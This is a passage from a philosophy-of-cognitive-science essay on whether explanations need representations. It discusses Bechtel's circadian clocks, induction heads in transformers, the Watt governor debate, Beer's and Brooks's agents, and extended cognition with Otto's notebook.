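Correlation is still one of the main ways to find representations. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire more when small, blob-like shapes move across their field. Bechtel says they count as bug detectors, and not just detectors of small moving blobs, because the frog responds to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs. This doesn't seem enough to solve the disjunction problem, because the frog's response is equally suited to catching small moving blobs, which in a pond are mostly bugs. Cummins would say that the response's success doesn't depend on which description we choose.

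Bechtel also distinguishes whether a state stands in for something from the format it uses to do so. A drawing, a list of directions and a table of coordinates could all represent a city's layout. Many disputes in cognitive science, such as whether mental images are more like pictures or sentences, are about format. A system without sentence-like symbols may therefore still contain representations.

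A representation has to be in a format its consumer can use. Suppose someone rotates the activation vectors of one layer in a neural network by a fixed angle before they reach the next layer. The rotation is reversible, so the vectors carry as much information as before. But the next layer's weights fit the old directions, so its output will probably be nonsense. A state can therefore carry the right information without standing in for anything, if no part of the system can use it.

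### How a body keeps time

Many animals stay active at the same hours even in constant darkness. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, attributes this to an internal representation of the time of day. In mammals the central clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region at the base of the brain. Research on fruit flies suggested how its cells keep time. The gene *per* codes for a protein, PER, which enters the cell's nucleus and suppresses the gene. Production of PER then falls, the remaining PER breaks down, and the gene becomes active again. The cycle takes about 24 hours. Biologists have since added more genes and a second feedback loop to this account.

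To count the cycle as a representation, Bechtel asks for evidence that it carries information about something outside the body and that the body uses that information. Many bodily rhythms carry no such information. Daylight affects certain cells in the eye, which send signals to the nucleus. There the signals increase the activity of mammalian versions of *per*, which keeps the cycle in step with the day. Evidence of use comes from rats, which lose their daily rhythms of drinking and movement when researchers destroy the nucleus. A transplant from another animal can restore the rhythm of movement. If the donor has a mutation that changes the length of its cycle, the recipient's behaviour follows the donor's cycle.

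The three components are therefore the time of day, the changing protein levels, and the organs and other clocks that use these levels to time their own activity. Without daylight, the cycle continues but gradually drifts from the true time. Bechtel holds that the cycle's content is still the time of day, because that is what the organs need information about. The body clock of a traveller who has just flown from London to Tokyo is also wrong.

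The vehicle here is a process rather than a fixed symbol. The same level of PER occurs once while it is rising and once while it is falling, so the level alone doesn't indicate the time. The direction and speed of change matter too.

Direct localisation was again only approximately right. When researchers separated cells from the mouse suprachiasmatic nucleus in a dish, the cells' cycles ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although whole mice are very regular. In the intact nucleus, the cells keep a common time by influencing one another. Other organs have clocks too, and rats without a suprachiasmatic nucleus still anticipate regular meals.

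Bechtel proposes that representations belong to control systems, where one part, the controller, regulates another, the plant. The controller has to carry information about the plant or its surroundings and use it to regulate the plant. He makes the same argument about the Watt governor. His position has changed slightly since 1998, when he explained function by a history of selection. In 2011 he says that a controller's states would be representations even if the controller had arisen by chance.

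The later view is easier to apply to AI systems, because a researcher can test what a state does now without reconstructing the system's training. Its conditions are also weak enough that a thermostat meets them, as do the chemical systems that steer bacteria. Bechtel presumes that the account extends from clocks to reasoning and problem solving, but he doesn't try to show this in the 2011 paper.

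### Induction heads

The circuit that continues "Marie Curie … Marie" with "Curie" is a good test for Bechtel's account because it has few parts. Researchers call its second part an induction head. Suppose a model with two layers of attention receives the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one.

A head in the first layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for B now contains the information "preceded by A", and the vector for C contains "preceded by B". At the final A, a head in the second layer computes a vector called a query, which depends on the current token, and compares it with a vector called a key at each position. The keys depend on the records. If sⱼ is the score for the match at position j, the head gives that position the weight

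wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the score is 5 for the position whose record matches A and 0 for the other three, the matching position gets a weight of 148.4/151.4, or 0.98, and the others get less than 0.01 each. The head therefore takes nearly all its information from the position of B and copies it forward, which makes B the most probable next token. *Making sense of transformer success* warns against taking "query" and "key" literally. The terms are left over from database searches, and the vectors are only the results of multiplying by learned matrices.

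In Bechtel's terms, the represented item is the fact that A came just before this position, the vehicle is what the first head added to the vector at B, and the consumer is the second head. The format suits the consumer because training has adjusted the second head's key matrix to the directions in which the first head writes.

On this account, a record can also be wrong. If a researcher swaps the records at B and C, the second head will give most of its weight to C, and the model will predict C. The record at C now represents A as having come before C, which is false.

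In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. These heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with only one layer of attention did not show this change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information from the preceding token, which an earlier head normally supplies, one-layer models changed too. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

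Later experiments support a narrower claim. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. They tested twelve language models on prompts that showed a few solved examples before a new problem. Performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads that were not also function vector heads had little effect. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may explain some of the original correlation.

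Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, also in 2025, found other heads that copy whole words or their meanings instead of single tokens. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models tended to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Induction heads thus seem to explain verbatim repetition well, but only a small part of how large models learn from a prompt.

### Does "stand-in" add anything to "cause"?

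The record at B is a cause of the model's prediction, but so are many other things, including the electricity supply and the factor by which the network rescales its activations. Calling the record a stand-in implies that, unlike the electricity supply, it varies with one particular fact about the text, and that this variation is why the second head finds the right place to copy from.

Someone could object that all this is still about causes. As with the adding network, an engineer who knew which activations affect which could predict the result of swapping the records without calling any of them false.

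This objection seems right if the aim is only to predict this one model. But the stand-in description captures what Olsson's ordinary models have in common with the altered ones. In the ordinary models, a separate head supplies the information about the preceding token, while in the altered ones it goes directly into the key. The vehicles differ, but the second operation in the ordinary models and the only one in the altered models both rely on something that stands in for the preceding token. This supports the advantage reading of "requires", not the indispensability reading.

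The content we get this way is also very modest, because the record represents only which token came before another, not anything about Marie Curie.

### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanistic explanations?

We can describe the induction circuit as a functional analysis, "find a match, then copy what followed it", or as a mechanism, by adding which heads do what. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that any functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of its structure left out, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the missing structure. In a short summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not a separate kind, because psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

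Craver's reason is that we otherwise couldn't tell a real explanation from a plausible story, since many different flow charts will turn the same inputs into the same outputs. He thinks that if the boxes in a chart don't correspond to real components, the chart either redescribes the behaviour or shows only how the system might produce it.

Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that this mixes up several standards. The evidence determines whether a model describes how a system actually works or only how it might work. The model's accuracy and level of detail are separate matters, so a model can be correct but coarse. We can apply all of these standards to an analysis that mentions no parts. For instance, a psychologist might analyse a child's ability to divide into abilities to copy, multiply and subtract numbers. She can test whether the child has each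 ability and uses it when dividing, without knowing anything about the child's brain.

Weiskopf also discusses models that do have components. ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories, has a node for every remembered example. A new animal activates the nodes for similar animals, and these activate a category such as "cat". A rival model, SUSTAIN, stores clusters that summarise several examples. Both explain categorisation in terms of representations and the processes that operate on them. Weiskopf claims that such a model can be a good explanation even though its parts may not correspond to parts of the brain. For example, a brain might compare new animals with individual remembered ones, as ALCOVE does, even if each memory is spread over thousands of cells that also take part in other memories.

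Piccinini and Craver could answer that a widely spread memory is still a component, just not a compact one. But if any pattern in the brain could count as a component, their thesis would rule out little. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement may be about tasks. If what a task is doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, then functional analysis differs in kind from mechanistic explanation. That independence is plausible for addition, since arithmetic determines the right answers whatever machine we use.

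Behaviour can supply some evidence that an analysis is true of a particular network, as Weiskopf says. Language models are artificial networks, so researchers can also inspect and alter every activation, and they have little excuse for not testing the analysis at that level. An analysis that fails that test may still describe the behaviour well, but it is wrong about how the network produces it.

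### What explanations of neural networks should include

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that its explanations are about the trained network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a chain of causes from input to output, and could be proved wrong by experiments.

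They think an explanation should do more than predict the network's outputs. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, a complete table of answers would match all the correct outputs of the network that does addition modulo 113, but none of the table's steps would correspond to the rotations inside the network.

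Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in saying that the network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would presumably deny that the network contains an explanation, since for them a mechanism explains nothing until somebody describes it. The claim that the computations are over representations assumes what a sceptic about representations would dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules. They treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that do generalise, and think the project is hopeless if this is false.

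They also believe that each network has a single ideal explanation, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into simpler features. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in the same place. Researchers often see this as a failure to reach the true features, but Williams and colleagues point out that biologists don't expect one correct level of description. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and a simple operation at one level often turns out to be a mechanism at the next. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does.

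That advice allows several good decompositions but not arbitrary ones, because each still has to predict the results of interventions. Researchers need to study behaviour as well as activations, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. The research on induction heads supports this. The two-step mechanism has held up well since 2021, and most later revisions concerned how much behaviour it explains.

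## Dynamical explanation: the case for doing without representations

By Bechtel's definition, even a thermostat contains a representation. Timothy van Gelder used an equally simple device, the Watt governor, to argue that minds may be more like the governor than like computers, and may work without representations. The dynamical explanations he favoured usually consist of equations in which the rate of change of each quantity depends on the current values of the others.

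### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A steam engine driving a mill's machines has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed even though the steam pressure varies and the machines start and stop, so somebody or something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve.

Van Gelder first imagines giving this job to a computer. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they match, it measures again. If they don't, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and goes back to the start. This computational governor stores numbers that stand for the speed and the pressure, and it works through a cycle of separate steps.

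James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, does none of this. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Watt's governor shows that we can't infer from an engine's steady speed alone that something inside is taking measurements and doing calculations. Van Gelder thinks cognitive scientists make this kind of inference about people too quickly, and the point applies equally to a robot or a language model. A task may seem to require measuring and calculating only because that is how we would do it ourselves.

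Van Gelder also has an alternative explanation to offer. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the speed of the engine, then

θ'' = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ'

Here θ' is the rate at which the angle changes and θ'' is its acceleration. The gearing between engine and spindle determines n, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r depends on the friction in the hinges. Spinning drives the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows them.

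The arms are at rest when θ' and θ'' are both zero. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, cos θ is then g/(l(nω)²). Suppose n is 1 and the arms are 0.5 m long, so that g/l is 19.62. When ω is 6 rad/s, a little less than one turn per second, cos θ is 19.62/36, or 0.545, and the arms settle at about 57°. When ω is 7 rad/s, cos θ is 19.62/49, or 0.400, and they settle at about 66°. Below about 4.4 rad/s, they hang straight down.

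While the engine's speed is changing, the angle of the arms lags behind it. Suppose the arms are at rest at 57° and the engine suddenly speeds up from 6 to 7 rad/s. The arms' acceleration depends on the engine's speed, so it jumps to about 5.9 rad/s², but the arms are still at 57°. A tenth of a second later they have risen less than 2° of the 9° they must rise to settle at the new speed. By then the valve has begun to close, so the engine's speed is changing again, along with the angle at which the arms would settle.

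A second equation describes how quickly the engine's speed changes, which depends on the valve and therefore on the arms. Together the equations describe one system in which the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. The computer's list of steps doesn't specify how long each step takes, but a regulator that responds too late is useless, so the explanation has to include timing. Van Gelder thinks the same is true of cognition.

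### Does the angle of the arms represent the speed?

Van Gelder gives four reasons to resist the tempting explanation that the governor works because the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel answers all four.

Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so van Gelder thinks nothing would be gained by adding them. Bechtel replies that an explanation posits representations if it relies on one state standing in for another, whether or not anyone uses the word. The governor has three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure turns the flywheel, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could move it. People rarely mention the arms' role because the device is simple enough for them to see it.

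Van Gelder also points out that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough to make the angle represent the speed. Bechtel agrees, but he also relies on the fact that the valve uses the angle and that Watt designed the governor so that it would.

Van Gelder argues that the angle of the Watt governor's arms isn't properly correlated with the engine's speed, because the two match only when the system is in equilibrium. Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong or out of date. There may be several steps between a cause and the effect that represents it, and each can cause a delay.

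This reply is stronger than it may look, because the angle's lag behind the speed causes a real fault. If the angle represents the current speed, it is wrong whenever the speed is changing, which is when the governor has work to do. Some early governors made engines "hunt", meaning the engines kept speeding up and slowing down around the right speed. One cause is that the arms can still be high after the engine has slowed, which keeps the valve too far closed. Calling the angle an out-of-date report of the speed describes this fault quite well, though van Gelder could answer that the equations predict it more exactly.

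Van Gelder considers his deepest reason to be that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thinks is too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. For example, a speedometer needle still shows a car's speed when the driver responds to it by adjusting the pedal, which changes the speed and moves the needle again.

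Bechtel seems to win this exchange, but only because his notion of representation requires so little. He admits that it makes representations fairly ubiquitous, and suggests that van Gelder and his allies may be rejecting something richer, such as concepts or sentence-like symbols. If so, the governor is a poor test case, because nobody thought it contained those.

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, doubts that the governor can show much about minds. Van Gelder suggests that minds may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that mathematicians use to define what is computable. But a Turing machine determines a precise class of systems, while the governor is a single example, and we can't tell from it which other systems are relevantly similar. Eliasmith also points out that van Gelder lets dynamical models of cognition contain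 representations, which could be attractors (the states towards which a system tends) or the paths a system takes through its possible states. If so many things can be representations, it is hard to see why the angle of the governor's arms can't be one.

Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, defends the slogan that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis. This more cautious position doesn't require giving up representations. A brain could change continuously, as the slogan suggests, and still contain states that stand for things.

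### Laws and mechanisms

Van Gelder claims that the computational governor, unlike Watt's, is "homuncular", meaning that we can divide it into parts with separate jobs as if each were a little agent. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, replies that Watt's governor also has parts with different jobs. These aren't the jobs in the computer program, since no part compares the speed with a target or calculates an adjustment. Bechtel concludes that researchers should find out what a system's parts do, and not assume that they correspond to the steps a person would list when describing the task. This is good advice for anyone studying a neural network, and van Gelder deserves some of the credit for it.

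Bechtel thinks some dynamical models differ from most cognitive science in a more important way, because they explain by general laws rather than mechanisms, a strategy Cummins called subsumption. One of his examples is James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer's model of decision making. Its equations relate quantities such as how much a person values an outcome and how strongly she prefers an action. These quantities are features of the decision, and the model doesn't identify them with interacting parts of the person.

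Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses the best-known case, a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If you wag both index fingers slowly, you can keep up either of two patterns. The fingers can move inwards and outwards together, or they can move in parallel like windscreen wipers. If you speed up, the parallel pattern breaks down and your fingers switch to the other one. The model describes this with one equation:

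φ' = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° when the fingers move inwards together and 180° when they move in parallel. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Suppose a is 1 and something nudges the fingers from 180° to 170°. If b is 0.5, φ' is about +0.17, so the fingers drift back to 180°. If b is 0.1, φ' is about −0.11, so they drift further away until they reach 0°. The parallel pattern becomes unstable when b/a falls to 0.25. The model also predicts that slowing down again won't bring back the parallel pattern, because the pattern at 0° is stable at every speed.

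The equation has no terms for muscles, nerves or representations. Versions of it also apply to how animals walk and how two people coordinate their movements. This generality is an advantage that an explanation in terms of one person's nerves wouldn't have.

Critics usually object that such a law describes the behaviour without explaining it. Defenders reply that the law also predicts what would happen in conditions nobody has tried. Zednik thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because we can't learn from the law why it holds or which systems it applies to. Fingers follow it because they behave as a pair of coupled oscillators, and one would have to study the nerves and muscles to find out why they do. Bechtel therefore regards laws and mechanisms as complementary. A good law specifies what needs explaining, which may keep researchers from looking for the mechanism behind something the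 system doesn't do.

Zednik's main claim is that other dynamical models do describe mechanisms. Equations are a language, and whether they describe a law or a mechanism depends on what their terms refer to. His first example concerns a mistake that infants make. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A and then hides it at place B, infants between about 7 and 12 months old often still reach for A. Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled this in 2001 with a field of activation, in which each point corresponds to a place the infant could reach for. The infant reaches when the activation at some point passes a threshold. The input to the field has three parts:

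S = S(task) + S(specific) + S(memory)

These are the constant features of the setting, the sight of the adult hiding the toy, and a trace of earlier reaches. Zednik treats them as the operations of a mechanism, and Thelen and colleagues speculated about where in the brain the field might be. Jean Piaget's explanation appealed to the infant's concept of an object, which the model replaces with simpler processes of seeing, reaching and remembering. But a memory trace that affects where the infant reaches looks like a stand-in for past reaches, so it isn't clear that the model does without representations, even though it does without Piaget's concept.

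### Robots without a map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an engineering case against representations in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Most robots at the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route in the model and then followed it. This was slow, and the plan could be out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. Brooks thought it better "to use the world as its own model", since a robot that can look again whenever it needs to has less reason to store a description.

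He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensing to action. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, adds up the forces and moves the robot accordingly. With this layer alone, Allen would stay in the middle of a room until someone approached, then move away without hitting anything. A second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a random direction every ten seconds or so. A third picks a distant place and steers the robot towards it, correcting the course when the lowest layer steers around an obstacle.

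Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part of Herbert that lined the robot up with a can sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Herbert used its own physical position where a more conventional design would use a stored message.

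Brooks explained these robots' behaviour by how their layers affected one another and responded to the surroundings, rather than with differential equations. These interactions explain how a robot can cross a busy room without a map of it, and why adding a layer doesn't require rebuilding the ones below.

Brooks's work doesn't show that his robots had no representations in Bechtel's sense. Allen's sonar readings vary with the distance of obstacles, and the motors use them because they do. The third layer also seems to need some record of where the robot was going. Brooks anticipated this objection and acknowledged that his processes passed numbers to one another, which someone could call implicit representations, but he thought one could interpret these numbers only by looking at the processes at both ends. Bechtel would accept that, since he thinks the use of a state determines what it stands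 for. Brooks did show that robots can manage without a central model of the world, at least when their sensors can provide all the information they need.

### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer's simulated agent, which he analysed in 2003, is a better test of dynamical explanation because Beer knew every equation that governed it. As Zednik describes it, the agent moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its brain is a network of 14 artificial neurons. Seven receive sensory input, two control movement, and the five in between affect one another as well as the motor neurons. Artificial evolution, rather than Beer, set the connections, and they stayed fixed during each trial.

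Sixteen equations describe the whole system. Fourteen are for the neurons, and the other two are for the horizontal position of the agent, x, and the height of the object, y:

x' = 5(m₁ − m₂)

y' = −3

Here m₁ and m₂ are the motor neurons' outputs, which range from 0 to 1. The object falls at a constant speed, and the agent moves faster the more these outputs differ.

The evolved agent unexpectedly moved from side to side under the falling object several times before either settling beneath it or moving away. Beer wanted to explain this scanning, which isn't obvious from the equations.

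He divided the system into the agent's brain and body and its environment. For every position of the object relative to the agent, he calculated the velocity that the agent would eventually reach if its sensory input stopped changing. The resulting map has regions where the agent tends to move towards the object and regions where it tends to move away. He then drew the agent's actual paths over the map. When the agent enters a region that favours the opposite direction, it turns round if it stays there long enough for its neurons to respond. If it is moving too fast, it overshoots and enters the next region. Scanning is a series of these turns and overshoots. Circles and diamonds produce different maps, so the agent finishes scanning in different places.

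The maps also show what would happen if the agent were different. A larger central region would make the agent catch more often, and a smaller one would make it avoid more often. Beer traced the map for circles back to four of the five neurons in the middle, whose separate contributions add up to approximately the same map. The fifth neuron made no significant difference.

Philosophers have often claimed that one can't explain a system mechanistically if its parts continuously affect one another, because no part has a function of its own. Zednik thinks Beer's analysis refutes this. It identifies two parts, what each does to the other, and how their interaction produces scanning.

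Beer's explanation doesn't mention an inner picture of a circle or any state that means "diamond". It is probably the best evidence for the dynamical view, because it explains a simple kind of recognition, while the governor only regulates speed. Still, this evidence is limited, because a mechanism's parts might turn out to produce and use representations. Zednik notes that other researchers have since looked for representations in Beer's agent and in the model of infant reaching.

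The object is also in view throughout the trial, so the agent has no need to remember it. In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams studied agents that saw one falling object and then had to catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger, so they had to keep some trace of the first object's size after it had gone. Beer and Williams described how the agents' states changed over time and measured how much information the neurons carried about the sizes. They regarded the two descriptions as complementary.

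### What does calling a state a representation add?

Chemero doesn't deny that the arm angle could satisfy a definition of representation like Bechtel's. But he argues that if the equations already predict everything the governor does, it isn't clear what we learn by adding that the angle represents the speed, and Bechtel's replies leave this question open.

Nielsen, who took up this challenge, accepts that a vague remark that the arms stand for the speed adds nothing to the equations. A representational account could add something only if it were about as detailed as the dynamical one, specifying exactly how the arms vary with the speed and, above all, how the valve uses that relationship. But such an account would no longer compete with the dynamical one, and Nielsen thinks we should then call it a dynamical account of the representational structure.

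Suppose the linkage is set so that the engine runs at 6 rad/s with the arms at 57°, and a mechanic replaces the half-metre arms with one-metre arms. The new arms reach 57° at only 4.2 rad/s, so the engine slows to about that speed. The equations alone predict this. The representational account adds that the arms now misrepresent the speed as higher than it is, because the valve still responds to their angle as it did before. That suggests two repairs, changing the arms or changing the linkage. The same account would also apply to an electronic governor with a faulty sensor, whose equations are quite different. As with the induction heads, content makes the explanation more general but isn't indispensable.

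Beer's work suggests that equations can predict everything and still leave much to explain, contrary to another assumption behind Chemero's challenge. Beer had all sixteen equations from the start, and he still had to find out why the agent scanned. His maps explain the scanning because they leave out most of the detail and group the agent's states by where they lead. A representational explanation groups them by what they track. The equations contain neither grouping, so it seems unfair to demand a justification for only one of them.

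### Language models as dynamical systems

A language model already meets the condition in Chemero's challenge, because its architecture and weights amount to a set of equations that predict every output. The Watt governor's equation helps us understand the governor partly because it is short, but nobody can understand a language model by reading its billions of weights.

In other ways language models fit van Gelder's view poorly. A transformer's repeated cycle of computing and adding a token is much more like the computational governor than the spinning arms of Watt's governor. Within a single pass, later layers don't affect earlier ones, so the layers lack the mutual influence that van Gelder thought was too subtle to be described as representation. Bechtel reports that van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port grouped feedforward networks with classical cognitive science but welcomed networks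 with feedback as dynamical systems.

Jeffrey Elman's small network from 1991 is a better example for the dynamical view. It had feedback and learned to predict the next word of a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a plural verb such as "feed", although the nearest noun is singular. Elman later proposed treating a word as something that pushes the network from one state to another, and grammar as a limit on which states can follow. On this picture, the network doesn't look up symbols or apply stored rules to them. But when Elman examined the 70 units in its middle layer, he found directions of variation that distinguished singular from plural subjects. He used dynamics to describe how the network's state changed and representation to describe what its states were about, and saw no conflict between the two.

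Eleni Gregoromichelaki and Gregory Mills argued in 2011, with Ruth Kempson and other colleagues, that people can finish each other's sentences without first working out what the other person intends to say. On their view, grammar guides speakers and listeners from one word to the next. The argument extends easily to a language model, which also continues a text word by word and needn't begin with a message to express, but it removes only one kind of representation, a plan or a guess about someone's intentions. The model still needs some way to carry the plural of "boys" forward to the verb. A transformer can look back at the word itself, much as Brooks's robots look again at the room, but it then has to work out which of several nouns is the subject, because the text doesn't label it.

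Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann make a different criticism in *Large models of what?* (2024), arguing that a language model isn't a linguistic agent. They belong to the enactive tradition, which treats cognition as something living beings do to sustain themselves. They see language as an activity that people take part in with their bodies and with one another, and in which they have something at stake. On their view, a collection of text records only part of that activity, and a language model has no body, doesn't take part as people do and has nothing to lose.

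They may well be right about this, but it doesn't follow that we can explain the model's behaviour without internal representations. A car's navigation system has no body or stake in the journey either, yet it uses a stored map. Likewise, finding a state that tracks the subject's number wouldn't show that a model uses language as people do. To show that representations are unnecessary, someone would have to do for a language model what Beer did for his agent: explain how it gets the verb right in sentences it has never seen, and predict what happens when its states are altered, without having to group those states by what they stand for.

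## Extended cognition, and Adams and Aizawa on where cognition ends

Brooks's robots looked at the room again instead of storing a description of it. People save effort similarly when they write down a phone number. Supporters of extended cognition hold that the written number can then be part of the person's thinking, much as a memory in the brain would be. Most of them accept that thinking uses representations, and deny only that these must all be inside the head. Many AI systems now write notes to files and read them later, so on this view the representation that explains what such a system does might be in a file rather than in the network.

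### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can check whether a shape fits by imagining it rotated, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button. They also found that players often use the button to check whether a shape fits, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that does the rotating. They think we would count the implant's rotation as part of her thinking, and that the button's rotation differs only in where it happens. Their general principle is that a process we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is cognitive wherever it happens.

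Clark and Chalmers' main example is about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down whatever he learns. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, in his notebook and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the information in the notebook guides him as Inga's stored memory guides her.

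Clark and Chalmers support this with an argument about explanation. If we said that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, we would have to add what is written there to every explanation of what he does. They call this "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly from the skin inwards but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook entry explains the difference.

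Adams and Aizawa are unimpressed by the appeal to simplicity. It is also simpler to say that a car doesn't want to start than to describe what is wrong with it, but nobody would build a science on such explanations. This comparison is a little unfair, since the notebook resembles a memory much more than a faulty car resembles a reluctant person. A better reply might be that the extra step is sometimes useful. If Otto ends up on 51st Street, he may have written down the wrong address or misread the right one, and we can't distinguish these without mentioning the notebook. (A doctor examining Inga would have to mention her memory for the same reason.)

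Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto rarely acts without consulting his, that he can easily get at the information, and that he trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, but they aren't sure that this is necessary. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, quote a later list of Clark's with three conditions:

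1. The resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it.
2. The person more or less automatically accepts what is in it, trusting it about as much as a clear memory.
3. The information is easy to access when the person needs it.

A guidebook that Otto consulted once would fail these conditions.

### Coupling and constitution

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa think that Clark and many others commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy": they infer from something's close interaction with a person that it is part of the person's thinking. The nerve that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. The heart and blood vessels affect how the kidneys filter blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

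Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that one could make the same joke about a brain cell. No single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral in front of it, but the neuron is still part of a system that can see spirals. Clark was asking when an object becomes part of a larger system that thinks, and he never claimed that coupling makes a pencil or a notebook think. He doesn't see what, other than some kind of coupling, could determine which parts belong to which system. He also says that he and Chalmers claimed that minds would extend in circumstances we can easily imagine, without any great advance in technology, not that every use of a tool extends the mind.

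Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, denies that there is such a fallacy. Nerves and muscles, for example, belong to one neuromuscular system even though neither is part of the other. In her view, coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system ends, once we have a minimal idea of what makes a system cognitive.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, complains that Adams and Aizawa never explain how to tell a mere cause from a constituent. He also rejects the idea that the mind starts in the head and then spreads into objects. He holds that a person who works through a sum on paper is thinking partly by writing and rearranging the numerals, though the tools themselves don't think.

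Adams and Aizawa seem right that interaction alone doesn't prove that cognition extends beyond the brain. But Clark also relies on the claim that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Adams and Aizawa need to show that this similarity isn't enough. They try to do so by proposing two conditions on what counts as cognitive.

### The first condition: non-derived content

Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition involves non-derived content. Inga's memory has such content, but Otto's notes have only derived content, so on their view the notes are neither beliefs nor memories. They argue similarly that the shapes on a Tetris screen are the shapes that need rotating, not representations of them.

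For Adams and Aizawa, this condition excludes only processes that involve no non-derived content at all. They reject the common reading that every part of a cognitive state must have non-derived content. They think a brain might use something like brackets or full stops, which stand for nothing themselves but help to organise states that do. A thought that John loves Mary would still be a cognitive state if the brain's version of it ended with a full stop.

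Clark first thought this concession allowed the notebook to count as cognitive, and later accepted that Adams and Aizawa hadn't meant it to. But he argues that the notebook qualifies anyway, because many states in Otto's brain have non-derived content while he reads the address and decides where to walk, so the process as a whole meets the condition. Piredda makes the same point. Adams and Aizawa would presumably answer that the process is in Otto's brain and that the page is only an input to it. The condition can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't specify how to divide what happens into processes, and so whether to assess the notebook alone, which fails the condition, or as part of Otto's reading and deciding, which meets it.

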